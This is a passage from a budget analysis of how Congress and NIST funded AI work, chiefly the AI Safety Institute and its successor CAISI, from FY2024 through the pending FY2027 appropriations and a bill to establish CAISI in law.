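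Congress allowed NIST to use "up to" $10 million "within the funds provided" to establish the AI Safety Institute. NIST could therefore have complied without spending anything on the institute, and any money it did spend had to come out of the $857.2 million it already had for STRS. Szakal likewise described this as a "reprogramming of NIST base STRS funding".

If NIST spent the full $10 million, it would have $847.2 million for its other STRS work, $43.3 million less than in FY2023. It had limited choice in what to cut. Szakal listed 16 other activities that NIST would continue at FY2023 levels, from quantum science and cybersecurity to research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can crack concrete foundations. The money for the institute therefore had to come from NIST's remaining work, or from existing AI projects if NIST counted the institute towards its AI minimum.

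The permission was still useful because the committees NIST would have had to notify had already agreed to the purpose and the amount. It also showed that Congress accepted an institute the administration had announced without asking Congress for money.

The senators who had pushed for the institute described the result more favourably. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators who wrote the January letter welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", dropping the words "up to". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, kept those words in a Senate Democrats press release but called the money a "down payment" on balancing safety with innovation. Neither he nor the four senators mentioned that NIST would have to take the money from its other work. "Initial funding" is therefore a defensible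 description of what the institute could receive, but a misleading one of what Congress gave NIST.

### The dispute over the cut

Critics argued that Congress was giving NIST more work and less money. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists asked Axios how NIST was supposed to meet its mandates from Congress and carry out the executive order after a cut of "nearly 12%". That figure overstates the effect on AI research, but even with a flat budget, NIST would have had to drop other work to meet the order's deadlines.

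Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, similarly told FedScoop that the cuts would harm competitiveness and national security and affect the workforce most. A Democratic committee staffer warned FedScoop that other areas of NIST's research could lose money to the AI Safety Institute, a risk that follows directly from the wording of the explanatory statement.

A Senate Republican aide replied that STRS had received a large increase in FY2023 and was still above its FY2022 level. NIST's figures support this. Excluding earmarks, the account rose from $812.4 million in FY2022 to $890.5 million in FY2023, then fell to $857.2 million in FY2024, which reversed a bit over two-fifths of the increase. That left the account 5.5% above its FY2022 level, but NIST had put inflation at about 4% for FY2024 alone, so the account probably paid for no more work than in FY2022. Since FY2022,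 NIST had also been given an executive order to carry out and an AI Safety Institute to set up, which the aide's reply doesn't address.

The two parties also disagreed about who was to blame. Haley Stevens, another Democrat on the committee, said the losses were "solely in the hands of Republicans". Frank Lucas, its Republican chair, was disappointed with the amounts too, but called the deal a "bipartisan, bicameral agreement" made under difficult fiscal conditions. Republicans had demanded the spending caps, which supports Stevens's claim about the overall shortage of money. But appropriators in the Democratic-controlled Senate had proposed $29 million less for NIST than House appropriators had under the same caps.

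Within the caps, Congress still decided how to divide the money. According to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks*, senators alone directed $218 million in NIST's accounts to projects they had chosen, more than 40 times the $5 million increase NIST had requested for AI.

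## How NIST paid for its AI work afterwards

In June 2024, with less than four months left in the fiscal year, Szakal confirmed that NIST would use up to $10 million of its existing laboratory budget to launch the AI Safety Institute. The money was for testing what AI models can do and for AI safety research.

AI still did better than the other technologies in the original request. NIST held quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications at FY2023 levels, although Congress had encouraged it to increase support for them. Szakal didn't say which programmes NIST cut to fund the institute, or whether they included existing AI projects.

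In July 2024 the institute also won an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to pay for federal IT projects. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2025. This may be part of the award, since the fund usually pays in instalments, but the entry doesn't mention AI.

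### The testbeds, the collaborative institute and the framework

NIST had planned to build its testbeds through the AI Collaborative Institute and to evaluate one benchmark on them in 2024, rising to ten in 2028. Szakal's budget briefings of June 2024, March 2026 and June 2026 don't mention the institute or give a count of benchmarks, so they don't show whether NIST met even the first target. Because the briefings are short presentations about money, the omission is only weak evidence that NIST dropped the plan.

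NIST and the National Science Foundation launched a joint institute in May 2023, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland. This may or may not be the institute NIST had in mind in its budget request. Either way, the launch cannot have depended on the requested increase, because Congress did not settle the FY2024 budget until ten months later.

The AI Safety Institute took over part of what the testbeds were meant to do. In its FY2025 request, NIST asked for money to "establish testing infrastructure" and to develop better methods for creating benchmarks, which suggests that it still lacked much of what it had wanted a year earlier. A later bill in Congress has one section on a programme to facilitate AI testbeds and another on a testbed that NIST and the Department of Energy would use to find new materials.

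NIST continued its work on the AI RMF without a dedicated funding increase. On 26 July 2024, 270 days after the executive order, it published the companion for generative AI that the order had called for. The companion describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests actions under the framework's four functions.

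Guidance of this kind mainly takes staff time and consultation, while a testbed also has to be equipped and run. NIST could therefore meet the order's deadline on a reduced budget and still be short of money for testing. The work its staff put aside to write the companion is unknown.

### A much larger request and a flat budget

For FY2025 the Biden administration requested $47.7 million more for AI, nearly ten times the increase it had sought for FY2024. Szakal gave four uses for the money:

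- research on how to develop AI safely
- testing infrastructure and benchmarks
- technical guidance and standards
- frameworks and good practices to help organisations measure AI risks

The fourth item is similar to the AI RMF work that NIST had left out of its FY2024 increase. More than 80 groups backed the $47.7 million in a joint letter.

NIST drew up its FY2025 request before the FY2024 cut, so Congress would have had to add far more than $47.7 million to fund it in full. NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million for FY2024, and NIST requested $975.0 million for them for FY2025, an increase of $117.8 million. About half of the increase was for new work on AI and quantum science. Most of the rest would have reversed the cut and covered inflation.

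Congress never passed a regular FY2025 budget for NIST and instead extended stopgap funding to the end of the year. The STRS account received $857.2 million, the same as NIST's own share of it in FY2024, so any extra money for AI again had to come from other laboratory work.

Earmarks disappeared that year, which tests the idea that they had taken NIST's money. The agency's total fell from $1,460.0 million to $1,157.0 million. Congress redirected none of that $303 million to NIST's laboratories, manufacturing programmes or buildings, which received exactly what they had the year before. A stopgap is designed to hold programmes level, so NIST might still gain from fewer earmarks in a regular budget, but the gain isn't automatic.

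The political case for the request had also weakened by then. The Biden administration had presented the request partly as a way to build on Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, about two months before Congress settled the FY2025 budget.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute had never had any power to regulate, so the change mainly affected its priorities.

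In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI:

- supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of US AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
- protecting US AI from adversaries

CAISI's name leaves out the word "safety", but some of the old work remains. In June 2026 Szakal described plans for CAISI to test commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The 2023 order had asked NIST for guidance and benchmarks on much the same dangers. Analysing the most advanced Chinese models is a newer emphasis.

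### More for AI from a smaller laboratory budget

The Trump administration's first full budget request would have cut NIST's laboratories by $150 million for FY2026. Congress rejected most of the cut. The table shows how the relationship between the requests and the final amounts reversed:

| NIST laboratory account without earmarks, $ million | Requested | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 994.9 | 857.2 |
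| FY2025 | 975.0 | 857.2 |
| FY2026 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| FY2027 | 729.2 | not settled |

Congress gave NIST's laboratories $137.7 million less than the Biden administration requested for FY2024 and $136.7 million more than the Trump administration requested for FY2026. The enacted amounts changed little between those years, while the requests fell by more than a quarter.

Trump signed the FY2026 law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Earmarks returned, totaling $663.2 million across NIST's accounts, more than twice their FY2024 level. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, reported that STRS had risen by $392 million. Earmarks accounted for all of that increase, and NIST's own research funding fell by $13.25 million, according to Szakal.

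The explanatory statement for FY2026 set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, whereas the FY2024 statement had only referred to the FY2023 level without giving a figure. The FY2026 statement also allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, the same ceiling Congress had set for the AI Safety Institute two years earlier.

NIST planned to spend $56.0 million on AI in FY2026, including $11.0 million on CAISI. Without CAISI, the total would be $45.0 million, below the required minimum of $55 million, so NIST evidently counts the centre towards that minimum. It's hard to say how much AI spending has grown since FY2023, because NIST gave no comparable total in its FY2024 submission. The $56.0 million is well below the $85.18 million that the 2020 AI act authorized for FY2024.

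AI was among the areas NIST chose to protect in FY2026. Funding for critical and emerging technologies, which NIST now defines as AI, quantum science and biotechnology, rose from $154.1 million to $203.4 million. Funding for core metrology, the basic measurement research and calibration services that NIST was founded to provide, fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million, with 120 fewer positions. NIST may have moved some projects from one heading to the other, but a simple relabelling would not explain why positions in critical and emerging technologies also fell, from 385 to 373. These totals don't show how much of the $49.3 million rise went to AI.

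NIST was constrained by more than a shortage of money. It ended FY2025 with $81.0 million of its laboratory funding not yet committed to salaries, contracts or grants, up from $51.2 million a year earlier. The critical and emerging technologies programme received $154.1 million in FY2025 but committed only $138.6 million, and it had the equivalent of 319 full-time staff for 385 positions. A late budget and the federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 would both have this effect. The programme's figures cover all three technologies, so AI may have been better or worse off than the average.

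Funding for maintenance and repairs to NIST's buildings rose to $128.0 million in FY2026, from $87.8 million the year before. About $57 million of that went to recurring costs. The projects Szakal listed were roofs, chillers and a central utility plant, and he didn't connect any of them to AI.

### The FY2027 request and the response in Congress

For FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration proposed the largest AI budget of any year for which NIST's submission gives a figure. AI was the only research programme for which the administration requested an above-inflation increase.

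| $ million | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 | +17.0 |
| Other AI work | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| All AI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
| Other laboratory work | 787.9 | 656.2 | −131.7 |
| All laboratory work | 843.9 | 729.2 | −114.7 |

CAISI would receive all of the added AI money. The rest of NIST's AI programme would stay at $45.0 million, a small cut after inflation. NIST also wanted to add 34 AI positions to the existing 93. In its FY2024 request, it had asked for four computer scientists across four technologies.

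The administration wanted to cut quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million after inflation. In 2023, AI had been one priority among several, with NIST asking for $5 million more each for AI, quantum science and biotechnology, but it is now the exception in a shrinking budget.

In April 2026, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work, including testing, security and research on how to interpret AI systems. The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY27 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

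The House bill would provide $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration requested and $118.5 million less than in FY2026. It would also restore the manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to eliminate and add $274.6 million in earmarks. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, gives no separate amount for AI or CAISI. If NIST still spent $73.0 million on AI under the bill, its other laboratory work would have to shrink by about 17%.

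On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft bill prepared for a committee vote. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the fields the committee wants NIST and two other science agencies to support. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts NIST's total at $1.1 billion but gives no figure for AI, CAISI or the laboratories. NIST's FY2026 total was about $1.18 billion without earmarks, so the Senate's figure is much closer to current funding than the $853.9 million request is. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* found the same pattern across most non-defence research accounts.

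In early December 2026, NIST was again running on stopgap funding, which was due to expire on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds as expecting another stopgap until February or March. Rounds was one of the four senators who had sought $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024. CAISI's $17 million increase would have to wait for a regular budget unless Congress made an exception.

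### A bill to make CAISI permanent

The Commerce Department created CAISI, so a future secretary could rename it again or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032.

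That $20 million is nearly twice CAISI's FY2026 budget but $8 million less than the administration requested for FY2027 alone. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called it insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

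Members were therefore choosing between $20 million and $100 million without an estimate of what the centre's tests cost. NIST's $5 million request in 2023 also lacked such an estimate.

Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader proposal. Their discussion draft of 2 June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), included a section on CAISI. According to Roll Call, the proposal would give the centre a legal basis, set safety rules for advanced models and limit many state AI laws. Those limits make it more contentious than the committee's separate bill, which still needed to pass the full House and the Senate after the June vote. If either became law, CAISI would still depend on appropriators for its money each year.
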